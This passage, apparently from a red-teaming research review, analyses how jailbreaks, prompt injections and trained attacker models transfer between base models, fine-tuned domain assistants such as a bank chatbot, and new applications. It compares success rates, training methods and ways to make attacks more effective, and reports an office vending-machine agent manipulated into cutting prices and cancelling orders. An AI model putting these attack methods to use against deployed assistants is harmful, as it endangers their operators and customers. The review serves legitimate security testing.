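Soft prompts did transfer consistently among a model and its fine-tuned versions. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model separately on Alpaca, Dolly and a third instruction dataset, saving a copy every 200 steps up to 800, which gave 13 models including the original. Many prompts worked as well on the new model as on the one they came from. For any two of these models, the average cosine similarity between representations of the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. Measures that ignore rotation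 were less informative. On one, some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99, about the same as the fine-tuned copies. Angell and colleagues' neighbour measure also ignores rotation, so it may be a poor guide to whether this type of attack will transfer.

A customer typing into the bank's chat window can send only text, not soft prompts, so the practical question is whether text attacks transfer. Gupta and colleagues tuned GCG suffixes on two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others, where success ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Input attacks can transfer but often don't. The proof guarantees transfer only when both models compute the same function, and fine-tuning is meant to change that function. A lightly fine-tuned assistant is nearly the reverse of the case in the proof, because its internal geometry stays almost the same while its answers change.

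*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the paper, identifies geometric alignment as the deciding mechanism. It attributes the transfer of text attacks partly to a shared tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, whereas each vision-language model converts images in its own way. Models from different developers often split the same text differently, but a fine-tuned model normally keeps its base model's tokenizer, so a GCG suffix should transfer more easily to the bank's assistant than to a competitor's model.

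### Light and heavy fine-tuning

The explanations lead to different predictions for a fine-tuned target. Here, "light" and "heavy" fine-tuning refer to how much the weights change.

| Explanation | After light fine-tuning | After heavy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Similar representations | Most attacks still work | Transfer becomes less certain, but may remain strong |
| Refusal direction | A strong push still works, a marginal one may not | Rotation weakens the push, but weaker refusals may make up for it |
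| Overfitting to the source | GCG suffixes may already fail, readable prompts should do better | Most GCG suffixes fail |
| Safety training | Little change unless the new data affects refusals | Success depends on what the new training taught about refusing |
| Where the attack acts | Attacks on text and on activations both carry over | Attacks on activations fail as the geometry drifts, attacks on text may still work |

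The results conflict most clearly on light fine-tuning. GCG suffixes transferred almost perfectly between OpenChat and Starling, as they should to a lightly fine-tuned copy if similarity were enough. They did not transfer as well to Tan and colleagues' models, and Jin and colleagues' GCG prompts lost much of their success early in fine-tuning. Overfitting explains these losses better than a change in the models' general similarity.

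Gupta and colleagues' soft prompts lost little or no effectiveness after fine-tuning on some of the same datasets, possibly because an attacker can adjust a soft prompt continuously and so optimize it well past the point where the model starts to comply. GCG has to choose whole tokens and may only just succeed. A small change to the weights would then undo many GCG attacks but few soft prompts. Differences in the models, the amount of training and the measures of success could also explain the different results.

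Fine-tuning aimed at refusals also helps distinguish the explanations. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, training Llama 3.1 8B against jailbreaks made it far less compliant with adversarial prompts but barely changed its general knowledge. Its representations of harmless prompts may well have stayed close to the original model's too. If so, the two models would be a highly similar pair with weak transfer, which Angell and colleagues never saw among their 380 pairs. Their similarity measure uses only harmless prompts, so it could easily miss a change confined to harmful ones.

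For heavy fine-tuning, the similarity and refusal accounts can predict opposite results. As the model drifts from the original, transfer should become less reliable, but if the same training weakens refusals, the transferred prompt may succeed more often than it did on the original. To separate these effects, a researcher could fine-tune one base model by increasing amounts, with and without refusals in the data, and measure at each stage the angle of the refusal direction and the success rates of plain requests, transferred prompts and a fresh attack. If the direction rotated and only the transferred prompts worked less often, that would favour the refusal account. If they worked less often while the direction barely moved, overfitting would be the better explanation.

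## What does an attacker lose by not knowing the subject?

Even a tester with an exact copy of the bank's assistant could miss its worst failures by not knowing enough about banking.

Knowing the subject helps a tester decide what to ask for. Someone who doesn't know how banks value collateral won't think to ask for help overstating it. Knowing the subject also helps with wording, because a request written in a professional's language may look like ordinary work. And a tester needs some knowledge to recognise a harmful answer, which an outsider may mistake for good service.

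An attacker can have only part of this knowledge. A tester who downloads a list of harmful banking requests doesn't have to think of them, but still has to word them well and judge the answers. Many experiments give every attack the same list of requests, so they can't measure what an attacker loses by not knowing what to ask.

### Attacks that never get written

Suppose an attacker model has a probability $p$ of writing a working prompt on each try. The chance of at least one working prompt in $N$ independent tries is again $1-(1-p)^N$, but here $p$ can be low because the attacker is ignorant, even if the target is weak. Take two attackers with 25 tries each against the same assistant. One knows little about banking and has a $p$ of 0.001, which gives it a 2.5 percent chance of finding a working prompt. The other knows the subject and has a $p$ of 0.05, which gives it a 72 percent chance.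 (Both values of $p$ are invented.)

More tries can make up for some ignorance. The first attacker would need 693 tries for an even chance of success, and the second would need 14. But if the attacker would never write a certain kind of request, $p$ is zero for that request and no number of tries will help. Attacker models also tend to repeat themselves, as Perez and colleagues' did with the word "invisible", so 25 real tries usually give a lower chance of success than 25 independent ones.

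Failing to recognise working prompts has a similar effect. If the second attacker notices only half of its working prompts, its chance of finding one it knows works falls from 72 to 47 percent.

### Knowledge from an encyclopedia

An attacker who doesn't know the subject may be able to look it up. Tu, Pan and colleagues (*Knowledge-to-Jailbreak*, 2024) trained an attacker model to turn a passage of knowledge about a subject into an attack prompt. They took 12,974 harmful prompts from six public collections, sorted them into 13 subjects, and paired each prompt with the most similar Wikipedia passage.

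On Llama-2-7B-Chat, fewer than 5 percent of the original prompts got an answer that scored above 5 out of 10 for harm. Attaching the passage raised the share to about 30 percent, and up to five rounds of rephrasing raised it to 63 percent, or 8,210 successful prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to produce such prompts from the passages alone.

They tested this attacker on eight models. Two of them, LawChat and FinanceChat, are domain models made with the same reading-comprehension method as the ones Cisco tested. For comparison, they also sent each target the existing prompt closest to the passage, both alone and with the passage attached. The table shows the percentage of prompts the targets answered.

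| Target | Seen subjects: prompt alone | With passage | Trained attacker | Unseen subjects: prompt alone | With passage | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawChat | 30 | 54 | 61 | 73 | 88 | 87 |
| FinanceChat | 29 | 62 | 62 | 71 | 85 | 83 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 12 | 43 | 49 | 65 | 83 | 78 |
| GPT-4 | 29 | 31 | 39 | 74 | 80 | 76 |
| Average of all eight | 36 | 55 | 57 | 74 | 85 | 83 |

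The passage helped about as much on Llama-2-7B-Chat (31 points) as on LawChat (24 points) and FinanceChat (33 points), so the domain models were no more sensitive to subject knowledge than the general one in this test. Subject knowledge may not explain all of the gain, because without a comparison using irrelevant passages, some of it could come from adding any respectable text.

On the six subjects outside its training, Tu and colleagues' trained attacker got fewer answers from six of the eight targets than the simpler method of attaching a passage. On economics, which was in its training, it did worse on all eight, although Tu and colleagues write that it significantly outperforms both alternatives and generalises to unseen subjects. Its answers in unseen subjects scored higher for harm on every target, at 5.3 to 5.5 compared with 4.0 to 4.6. But the judge was the same Llama-2-7B model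 that had selected the training examples, so the attacker may have learned to produce what that judge scores highly.

The unseen subjects, which included management, computer science and geography, were also an easy test. There were only 91 items, and the targets answered 74 percent of them, including almost every geography prompt, with no passage and no trained attacker. This left little room for a trained attacker to show its skill.

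A separate test on chemistry, which barely appeared in the training data, is more informative. Tu and colleagues gave the attacker Wikipedia summaries of 100 hazardous chemicals and asked human experts to write prompts from the same material. The attacker's prompts led to answers about as harmful as those from the experts' prompts on seven targets, and more harmful on Vicuna. An encyclopedia entry may therefore supply much of the knowledge an attacker needs to decide what to ask, at least when the judge is a small general model that may be weak in chemistry.

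### Asking as a professional would

The wording of a request can matter much more than its subject. In *RiskAtlas*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the public database Wikidata to list important concepts in medicine, finance, law and education. A language model wrote openly harmful requests about each concept, and these were then rewritten in indirect, professional language. The researchers sent 200 requests of each kind to six general-purpose models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three judge models scored the answers, and an attack counted as a success if at least two of them agreed that it was.

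The open requests succeeded 15.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 5.2, 6.9 and 23.9 percent for three standard lists of general harmful requests. A specialised subject alone therefore gave no great advantage. The rewritten requests succeeded 61.6 percent of the time.

Another of Zheng and colleagues' experiments suggests that professional knowledge doesn't explain the rise. They compared rewriting requests with and without a card of related concepts from the field. With up to 30 rewrites per request, plain rewriting succeeded in 42.2 percent of cases, rewriting with the card in 37.9 percent, and alternating between the two in 45.1 percent. However, the rewriting model was a version of Llama-3.1-70B, which already contains a good deal of medical and legal knowledge. The experiment therefore didn't test an attacker with no knowledge of the field, who might gain much more from the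 card.

The rewritten requests also transferred well. Zheng and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to decide when a rewrite had succeeded, and the requests that worked on it also worked 84.9 percent of the time on the other six models. These requests use ordinary language, like the persona jailbreaks in Angell and colleagues' study, which may explain why they remained effective on other models.

*Into the Gray Zone* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a professional context makes models less likely to refuse harmful requests in every field or only in its own. It paired eight harmful requests, one per subject, with contexts from a range of subjects, and ran them on Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. Harm scores were usually highest when the context matched the request, so an attacker who knows only one field would gain mostly within that field. But because each subject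 had only one request, an unusual request could distort the result for a whole field.

Their main attack drew its context from AI safety research, whatever the subject of the request, and succeeded 99.0 percent of the time on seven general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The best of five earlier methods, X-Teaming, averaged 69.9 percent. A general way of presenting requests thus worked across ten categories of harm without the attacker needing to know much about any of them.

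The number of tries accounts for part of this success. The attack generated eight wordings at a time and kept the most harmful result. With a single wording, its success rate on GPT-5.2 fell from 93 to 54 percent. The judge, also GPT-5.2, was more lenient than human reviewers. In a check of 20 requests on each of four models, it counted 90 to 100 percent as successes, while the reviewers counted 65 to 90 percent.

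Hung and colleagues also attacked two medical models, Meditron3-8B and BioMistral-7B, and succeeded with all 100 medical requests on each. They ran no other attack on these models for comparison. Since the same attack succeeded almost every time on general models, the result can't show whether medical training made these models easier or harder to attack.

### Two tests in finance

Two studies of financial misconduct report very high success rates, but neither identifies any of its targets as tuned for finance. In *Learning to Conceal Risk*, Cheng, Jin and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that makes a conversation of up to five rounds look like legitimate financial business. They tested it on nine general models with 522 harmful instructions covering fraud, tax evasion, insider trading and similar offences. Existing general collections supplied 240 of the instructions. GPT-4o wrote or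 adapted the other 282, and three experts in financial regulation reviewed them.

The finance attack succeeded 93.2 percent of the time on average, and 95.0 percent with the addition of a small model that learned how well to hide each request. X-Teaming, which is not designed for finance, reached 88.4 percent on the same instructions and beat the finance attack on Claude Sonnet 4, by 81.6 to 78.5 percent. The finance-specific design therefore added at most about 7 points on average. General methods differed from each other by far more, since Crescendo, which escalates a conversation step by step, averaged 26.8 percent.

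This comparison covers only the wording of the attack. X-Teaming received the same expert-reviewed instructions, so it didn't have to work out what counts as misconduct in finance. An attacker without those instructions might have done much worse.

Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, worked with financial experts to write 989 prompts on subjects from insurance fraud to sanctions evasion. Nine open models gave harmful answers to between 53 and 92 percent of the prompts on the first attempt. After an attacker model rewrote the failed prompts over several rounds, the range rose to between 80 and 99.5 percent.

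The study didn't compare its attack with another attack or test it on general requests, so its results don't show how much the financial expertise contributed. The prompts also came with standing instructions that encouraged frank explanations of financial crime. A bank would be unlikely to give its assistant such instructions, and a customer couldn't normally change them.

Dimino and colleagues also measure severity, because a vague description of fraud does less damage than a usable plan. Their score weights harmful answers at one third, two thirds or one, and takes off up to a fifth for disclaimers. It also gives credit for safe alternatives and penalises disagreement between judges. By the fifth round, Qwen3-32B had given harmful answers slightly more often than Olmo-3-32B-Think (99.5 against 98.6 percent), but Olmo had the worse severity-based score. Three judge models rated severity,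 so the accuracy of the ratings is limited by those models' knowledge of finance.

### Recognising specialised harm

General safety filters can miss harm that a professional would notice. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "haircuts", which in finance are reductions applied to an asset's value to allow for risk. A filter that recognizes only the everyday meaning won't detect that a request to hide haircuts is a request to mislead someone about what an asset is worth.

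Choi and colleagues trained a filter on general and specialised examples, then compared it with existing filters on 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law. The table shows each filter's F1 score out of 100, which combines the share of harmful items it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Filter | Harmful requests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.5 | 0.6 |
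| Llama Guard | 59.3 | 46.5 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 77.4 |
| Aegis-Guard (defensive version) | 82.9 | 87.2 |
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| ExpGuard without specialised training data | 85.3 | 92.0 |

A score below 1 means the filter caught well under 1 percent of the harmful items. Two other widely used tools, Detoxify and Perspective, did equally badly. These tools mainly detect openly offensive language, and a polite question about hiding losses contains none. Llama Guard, the judge that Chao and colleagues chose for PAIR, did better but still missed many harmful items.

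ExpGuard's advantage is smaller than the paper's main comparison suggests. Choi and colleagues emphasise a gain of 15.3 points over WildGuard on harmful answers, but the gain over Aegis-Guard, the best general filter on those answers, is 5.5 points. Specialised training data mattered mostly for requests. Removing it lowered ExpGuard's score by 8.0 points on requests and only 0.7 on answers, perhaps because harmful content that is only implied in a request is explicit in a compliant answer.

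Large general models may already have enough domain knowledge to recognise most of this harm. Three of them labelled the test items, and authors with banking experience then checked the financial ones. Agreement was almost perfect, at 0.89 for requests and 0.98 for answers on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. These authors corrected the models' labels instead of labelling from scratch, which probably raised the agreement scores, and no doctors or lawyers checked the other two fields. Some labels are also debatable. For example, one request marked as harmful concerns arbitrage betting, which isn't always illegal.

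If the bank uses a weak filter to protect the assistant, professionally worded attacks get through and the real success rate rises. If it uses the filter to judge test results, the filter misses harmful answers and lowers the measured success rate, so the bank may think the attacks failed.

An attacker's ability to judge answers matters less when the attacker can use all its attempts. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two attacker models and changed only the judge that gave them feedback. A better judge hardly affected whether at least one of 25 prompts worked, but it raised the success rate of the prompt it ranked highest. Good judgement is therefore most useful to an attacker who prepares prompts on a surrogate and can send only one to the real target.

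### General capability and persuasion

Panfilov and colleagues' main results suggest that subject knowledge may matter less than general capability. All 29 of their targets were general models, and an attacker's average success across them rose almost in line with its MMLU-Pro score. The correlation was stronger for the social-science parts of the test than for the STEM parts. The researchers suggest that good attackers may rely on psychological insight and persuasion, but say that the correlations don't establish a cause.

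Subject knowledge could still explain part of this pattern. The non-STEM parts of MMLU-Pro include law, business, economics and health as well as psychology, so a high score there doesn't measure persuasion alone. The STEM scores may also be less reliable. Vicuna-7B, for example, scored 12 percent in chemistry, where guessing among ten options would give 10 percent. Scores this close to guessing are a poor measure of what a model knows, which would weaken any correlation. The attacks also used 50 general harmful requests, most of which needed little specialised knowledge.

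The study also provides a formula for predicting success from the gap in capability between attacker and target. Let $a$ be the attacker's MMLU-Pro score and $t$ the target's, both as fractions between 0 and 1. The formula first converts each score with the logit function, $\operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which stretches differences near 0 and 1. The capability gap is

$$\delta=\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t),$$

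and the predicted success rate $s$ satisfies

$$\operatorname{logit}(s)=1.73\,\delta-0.79.$$

The slope of 1.73 determines how quickly success changes with the gap, and the intercept of −0.79 gives the prediction when attacker and target score the same. Both are medians across the targets.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Capability gap | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 68% |
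| 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.62 | 0.85 | −1.25 | 5% |

The strongest attacker in the study scored 0.62, but it would have needed about 0.72 to reach a predicted success rate of 50 percent against an equally capable target. The predictions are for the most successful of four attack methods, with up to 25 tries per request. They exclude the Llama 2 models and Llama-3-8B, which resisted attacks much better than their scores would suggest, so a target's safety training can matter more than its general capability.

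The formula has no term for subject knowledge. If the bank's fine-tuning left the assistant's MMLU-Pro score unchanged, the formula would predict the same result as for the original Llama, even for an attacker who knew nothing about banking. Subject knowledge may still matter, but Panfilov and colleagues didn't vary it independently of general capability.

The finance results are far higher than the formula predicts. Cheng and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as their attacker, which scores about 0.6 on Panfilov and colleagues' version of the test. For that attacker against a target that scores 0.80, the formula predicts a success rate of 8 percent. Their attack succeeded 98.3 percent of the time on OpenAI's o1, a much more capable model than Llama 3.3.

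Financial knowledge is unlikely to explain most of that difference. On the same instructions to o1, X-Teaming succeeded on 85.1 percent and Crescendo on 7.9 percent, a gap of 77 points between two general attacks, neither designed for finance. Panfilov and colleagues also found that stronger methods shift the curve, so its median values are a poor guide to an attack they didn't test. Cheng and colleagues used different instructions and a different standard of success, so it is unsafe to compare the percentages directly.

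### Separating the explanations

General capability, persuasive skill and subject knowledge tend to rise together in larger models, so comparing existing models can't easily separate their effects. A researcher could make three copies of one attacker model and train the first further on financial text, the second on persuasive conversations about other subjects, and the third on an equal amount of unrelated material. The researcher would check that the copies still had similar MMLU-Pro scores, then use each copy to run the same attack method on both financial and general requests.

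| What drives success | Finance-trained attacker | Persuasion-trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | No better than the third copy | No better than the third copy |
| Persuasion | No better than the third copy | Better on both kinds of request |
| Subject knowledge | Better on financial requests only | No better than the third copy |

More than one explanation could be true, in which case both specialised attackers would improve. The researcher would also need to run the experiment twice, once giving the attackers a list of harmful requests and once giving them only a broad goal, such as getting the assistant to help with fraud. If the finance-trained attacker did better only when it had to devise the requests itself, its advantage would come from knowing what to ask. If it did better even with the list, its knowledge would also be helping with the wording. Financial experts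 would have to judge the answers without knowing which attacker had obtained them.

Finally, each attacker would need to attack both the original Llama and a copy fine-tuned on banking data. If financial knowledge helped equally against both, that would mean ignorance of banking weakens an attack on any model, as Tu and colleagues' figures tentatively suggest. If it helped more against the fine-tuned copy, that would mean domain training creates weaknesses that only an informed attacker is likely to find.

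## Do trained attacker models carry over to new targets and applications?

After training an attacker model against the original Llama, a tester can attack the bank's assistant by replaying saved prompts that worked on Llama, having the attacker write new prompts, or continuing the attacker's training on the assistant's replies. Replaying saved prompts requires no earlier access to the assistant, but continued training requires thousands of its replies, and the bank may well notice that many hostile queries.

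Trained attackers carry over very unevenly. Some succeed on nearly every attempt against the model they trained on but fail completely against other models. Others do better against a new target than against the original.

### Why training makes an attacker specialise

Many methods reward the attacker for prompts that succeed and penalise it for writing differently from the starting model. Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability that the starting model writes the prompt $x$, $p(x)$ the probability after training, and $r(x)$ the prompt's average reward on the source model. Training looks for the policy $p$ that maximises

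$$\sum_x p(x)\,r(x)-\beta\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $p$ has moved from $p_0$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The two sums combine into

$$-\beta\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}.$$

Apart from a constant, this is $-\beta$ times the divergence between $p$ and a distribution proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore

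$$p^*(x)=\frac{p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each prompt's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its reward.

In an invented example, the starting model is a million times less likely to write a certain banking prompt than a certain generic one. The banking prompt always works on the assistant (reward 1), and the generic prompt never does (reward 0). If the tester trains directly on the assistant with $\beta=0.1$, the banking prompt's probability grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, relative to the generic one. The trained model is still about 45 times more likely to write the generic prompt, which never works.

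| $\beta$ | Growth factor for the banking prompt | Banking prompt compared with the generic one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 6,700 times rarer |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 45 times rarer |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 485 times more common |

Halving the penalty solves the problem here, but a weak penalty also lets the attacker concentrate on a handful of prompts.

Training an attacker on the wrong model can make it less likely to produce prompts that work on the target. If the generic prompt works on the original Llama and the banking prompt fails there, training on Llama with $\beta=0.1$ makes the banking prompt 22 billion times rarer than the generic one. Training on the assistant next, with the trained attacker as the new starting point, only cancels the first round and leaves the banking prompt a million times rarer. Starting again from the untrained attacker would have worked better. But when mostly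 the same prompts work on both models, starting from the trained attacker helps.

The formula describes the best possible policy, which real training may not find. The attacker has to write the banking prompt at least once before it can earn a reward, and that may never happen if the odds are a million to one. Some methods also leave out the penalty. *Climbing the Hill*, for example, replaces it with a bonus for varied output, so the formula fits that attacker only loosely.

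### From one target to another

An early comparison shows how badly a specialised attacker can fail on new targets. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, trained several attackers against Gemma-2B, then tested 1,024 prompts from each on ten other models. One attacker used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, with the penalty described above. It drew harmful replies from Gemma-2B 98 percent of the time and from Mistral-7B 91 percent of the time, but never from the other nine models. The attacker had ended up writing nearly the same prompt every time, even though the penalty should have kept some variety.

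Lee and colleagues trained their own attacker with a GFlowNet, a method that teaches a model to produce each prompt with probability proportional to its score, which here has the same form as $p^*$, instead of pursuing only the highest score. They then took the attacker as it was before this training and fine-tuned it on the best prompts they had collected. This attacker succeeded 85 percent of the time on Gemma-2B and between 23 and 77 percent of the time on the ten other models. It averaged 69 percent on three other Gemma models and 25 percent on three Llama 2 models.

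In the paper's results for one of these targets, Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attacker trained on Gemma succeeded 27 percent of the time, while an attacker trained on Llama by the same method succeeded 63 percent of the time. This suggests a transfer loss of about 35 points. Each attacker generated its own harmful requests, so part of the difference could come from the content of the requests rather than the way they were posed.

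Lee and colleagues also found a faster way to adapt the attacker. They took the prompts saved during training on Gemma, scored them again on the new target, kept the ones that worked, and fine-tuned the untrained attacker on those. This skips the slow stage of training, which took nearly 42 hours with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the target, compared with two hours for the fine-tuning. In tests on five new targets, the adapted attackers did clearly better than attackers transferred directly. But rescoring can only select from prompts that the attacker wrote for Gemma. If none of them concerned banking, a bank's tester would gain little from this method.

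Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier reports that trained attackers transfer poorly to newer targets. This is true of the REINFORCE attacker but not of some later ones. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Jailbreak-R1, a 7-billion-parameter attacker trained by reinforcement learning and released in 2025, on four models. At least two of them, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, came out after Jailbreak-R1. With 120 attempts per request and no further training, Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on an average of 61 percent of requests, compared with 38 percent for an untrained attacker built on the same model. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 58.5 and 27 percent.

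Jailbreak-R1 had thus learned something in training that still worked on newer models, though perhaps nothing very sophisticated. The same untrained attacker averaged 68 percent when it followed ReNeLLM, a fixed procedure that rewords a request and hides it in a task such as completing a story.

### Policies that choose instead of write

Zymet and colleagues trained small networks to choose harmful queries and tactics. These networks are easier to move to a new target because a separate, unchanged model writes the prompts. They trained each network for 10,000 attempts on either Mistral-7B or Llama-3-70B, then ran it on the other model for 5,000 attempts without retraining. A cautious version kept trying a wide range of combinations, while an aggressive version concentrated on those that had already worked. The table gives success rates in percent.

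| Target and version | Random choice | Trained on this target | Trained on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, cautious | 25.2 | 36.3 | 31.2 |
| Mistral-7B, aggressive | 25.2 | 56.7 | 55.5 |
| Llama-3-70B, cautious | 8.8 | 15.5 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3-70B, aggressive | 8.8 | 45.0 | 25.4 |

Every transferred network beat random choice. The clearest loss was nearly 20 points, when the aggressive network was moved from Mistral to Llama, the harder target. The cautious network seemed to gain 3 points from the same move, but the comparison favours the transferred networks because they had finished training before their attempts were counted. Success rates for networks trained on the target cover all 10,000 attempts, including the early ones made with almost no training. The true losses are therefore probably larger than those in the table.

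The networks may also have transferred mostly because they had learned which requests are easy to get answered. They could choose among about 50,000 harmful queries, and both targets may readily answer some of the same ones. Consistent with this, the aggressive networks narrowed their range of queries much more than their range of tactics. A bank's tester who needs to know whether the assistant will help with one particular fraud can't substitute an easier query.

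### Six newer targets

*Climbing the Hill* trained a model with only 4 billion parameters to write prompt injections against GPT-5.6-Terra, then tested it on six other models using AgentDyn, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles software, shopping and everyday tasks. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded and the percentage of cases in which at least one of ten attempts did.

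| Target | One attempt | Any of ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra (used in training) | 18.3 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0 | 87.1 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4 | 47.3 |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2 | 35.5 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6 | 21.8 |

Before training, the attacker almost never succeeded against any of the six models. After training, it did better against three of the new targets than against GPT-5.6-Terra, so it had clearly learned more than Terra's quirks. One of the three was GPT-6-Luna, which belongs to a later generation.

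Transfer in the opposite direction, from an easy target to a hard one, can fail almost completely. An attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini did well against that model, but after further training on GPT-5.6-Luna, it succeeded on only 0.4 percent of single attempts against Luna. Starting with GPT-5-nano instead raised the success rate to 66.3 percent. However, an attacker that went straight from GPT-5-nano to training on Terra reached only 0.9 percent against Terra, and it needed to train on Luna in between.

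The reason lies in how the attacker learns. For each task it writes a group of $K$ prompts and compares their rewards. If all of them fail or all succeed, there is nothing to compare and the attacker learns nothing. If each prompt has a chance $s$ of success, the probability of a useful group is

$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K.$$

With groups of ten, about 1 group in 100 is useful at a success rate of 0.1 percent, and 40 in 100 are useful at 5 percent. A transferred attacker that rarely succeeds may therefore still be valuable, because it succeeds often enough to learn from. An attacker trained on the original Llama would probably succeed that often against the bank's assistant, unless the bank had also trained the assistant to resist attacks.

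### Training again on the new target

Further training on Muse-Spark-1.2, one of the six new targets, greatly improved the attacker transferred from GPT-5.6-Terra. Its success rate on single attempts against Muse-Spark-1.2 was 14.2 percent before this training and 61.9 percent after it. The gap of nearly 48 points shows how much better the same small model could do, but it isn't a clean measure of transfer loss because the improved attacker had more training in total.

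The researchers then tested both attackers on Muse-Spark-1.3, a newer version that resists prompt injection better, according to its developer, Meta. Without any training on the new version, the attacker trained on Muse-Spark-1.2 succeeded on 45.4 percent of attempts, about three quarters of its success rate on the older version. The attacker trained on GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded on 6.7 percent. This is the study's closest case to moving from the original Llama to the bank's assistant, though a developer's update may change a model quite differently than fine-tuning on customer-service records does.

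Hu and colleagues take specialisation further by training the attacker during the attack. Their method, Red-TTT, divides the 120 attempts on each request into 15 rounds of eight. After each round, it scores the target's replies, updates a small LoRA adapter on the attacker, and then generates the next eight prompts. It discards the adapter before starting on another request or target.

Red-TTT raised Jailbreak-R1's average success rate from 61 to 79 percent with the same number of attempts, with gains of 12.5 to 23 percentage points on individual targets. The attacker's earlier reinforcement learning had therefore left substantial room for improvement on each target.

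These gains are probably inflated, because the classifier that helped reward the attacker during training also judged its final success. Hu and colleagues checked this for the untrained attacker by giving its results to an independent judge. Red-TTT's average advantage over plain repeated sampling fell from 19 points to 9, and on gpt-oss-20b it fell from 20 points to 4. They report that the advantage also persists when they replay the finished prompts on models not used in training, so a prompt produced by very narrow training can still work on other models.

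### Attackers that learn to probe

OpenAI's attacker, *GPT-Red*, sends trial attacks to the target, reads the results and revises its prompt before submitting a final version. Such an attacker can work well on new targets even if its individual prompts don't, because part of what it has learned is how to find a target's weaknesses. OpenAI trained an early version against nine fixed models and tested the attacks it found for each one on the other eight, where they often worked less well.

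OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a varied group of defending models that learned to resist it. The paper states, without giving data, that when only the attacker was trained, it did well mainly against the defender it had trained on and was more likely to settle on a single kind of attack.

GPT-Red's tests on new systems are encouraging for OpenAI's approach, but it is hard to calculate a transfer rate from them. In one test, GPT-Red had to make a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini leak data in ten new scenarios, working within software it had not used in training. GPT-5.5, from which OpenAI had trained GPT-Red, matched it on the easier scenarios and then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth over $100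 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

Before GPT-Red attacked the vending machine, OpenAI gave it a description of the system and a simulation on which to test its messages. The result shows that a trained attacker can adapt to an unfamiliar application when it has a good stand-in to practise on. The bank's own testers could easily provide one, but an outsider usually couldn't.

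A target that resists one trained attacker may still be weak against another. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4 percent of the time in a set of held-out scenarios. Yet the much smaller attacker in *Climbing the Hill* reached a 66.3 percent success rate on GPT-5.6-Luna after training against that model. The two studies used different scenarios, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but attacks on this generation of models could still work despite GPT-Red's low success rate.

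### New goals

An attacker may also have to pursue goals that were missing from its training. Padmakumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one set of goals and tested it on another, chosen to include kinds of misbehaviour that safety datasets seldom cover. Training raised the model's success rate from 33.9 to 85 percent on the goals it had seen, but only from 20.9 to 29.4 percent on the new ones.

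Part of that contrast comes from the scoring. A judge model scored the familiar goals, while simple detection programs scored the new ones and can miss a success that takes an unexpected form. For some new goals, both attackers scored zero because the automatic process that wrote their instructions had changed the goal into something the detector didn't check for.

The attacker also shows signs of specialising. Its success on familiar goals was highest after three passes through the training data, but its success on some new goals peaked earlier, and Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that it may overfit after the first pass. They chose their main version of the attacker by its performance on familiar goals. Another version, trained against Qwen3-8B, reached 37.8 percent success on the new goals. A tester who chooses an attacker by its results on general harmful requests could likewise end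 up with one that does poorly on banking.

Zymet and colleagues report a much better result on new requests. They gave their network 400 unfamiliar requests and let it choose only the tactic. It succeeded on 93.4 percent of those sent to Llama-3-70B, the model it had trained on. But it had up to 150 attempts at each request, and they didn't test random tactics with the same number of attempts. At the success rate of random choice in their main experiment, 150 independent attempts would almost always include a success, so the 93.4 percent is little evidence of what the network had learned.

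### New applications

The same model can be much easier to attack in one application than in another. The attacker in *Climbing the Hill* trained only on AgentDyn's software tasks, which involve GitHub. Against GPT-6-Luna, it succeeded on 48.2 percent of single attempts in those tasks, 14.4 percent in everyday tasks and 2.4 percent in shopping tasks. Training on the software cases themselves explains some of the difference, but not all of it, because the same attacker did best on everyday tasks, at 67.4 percent, against Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD.

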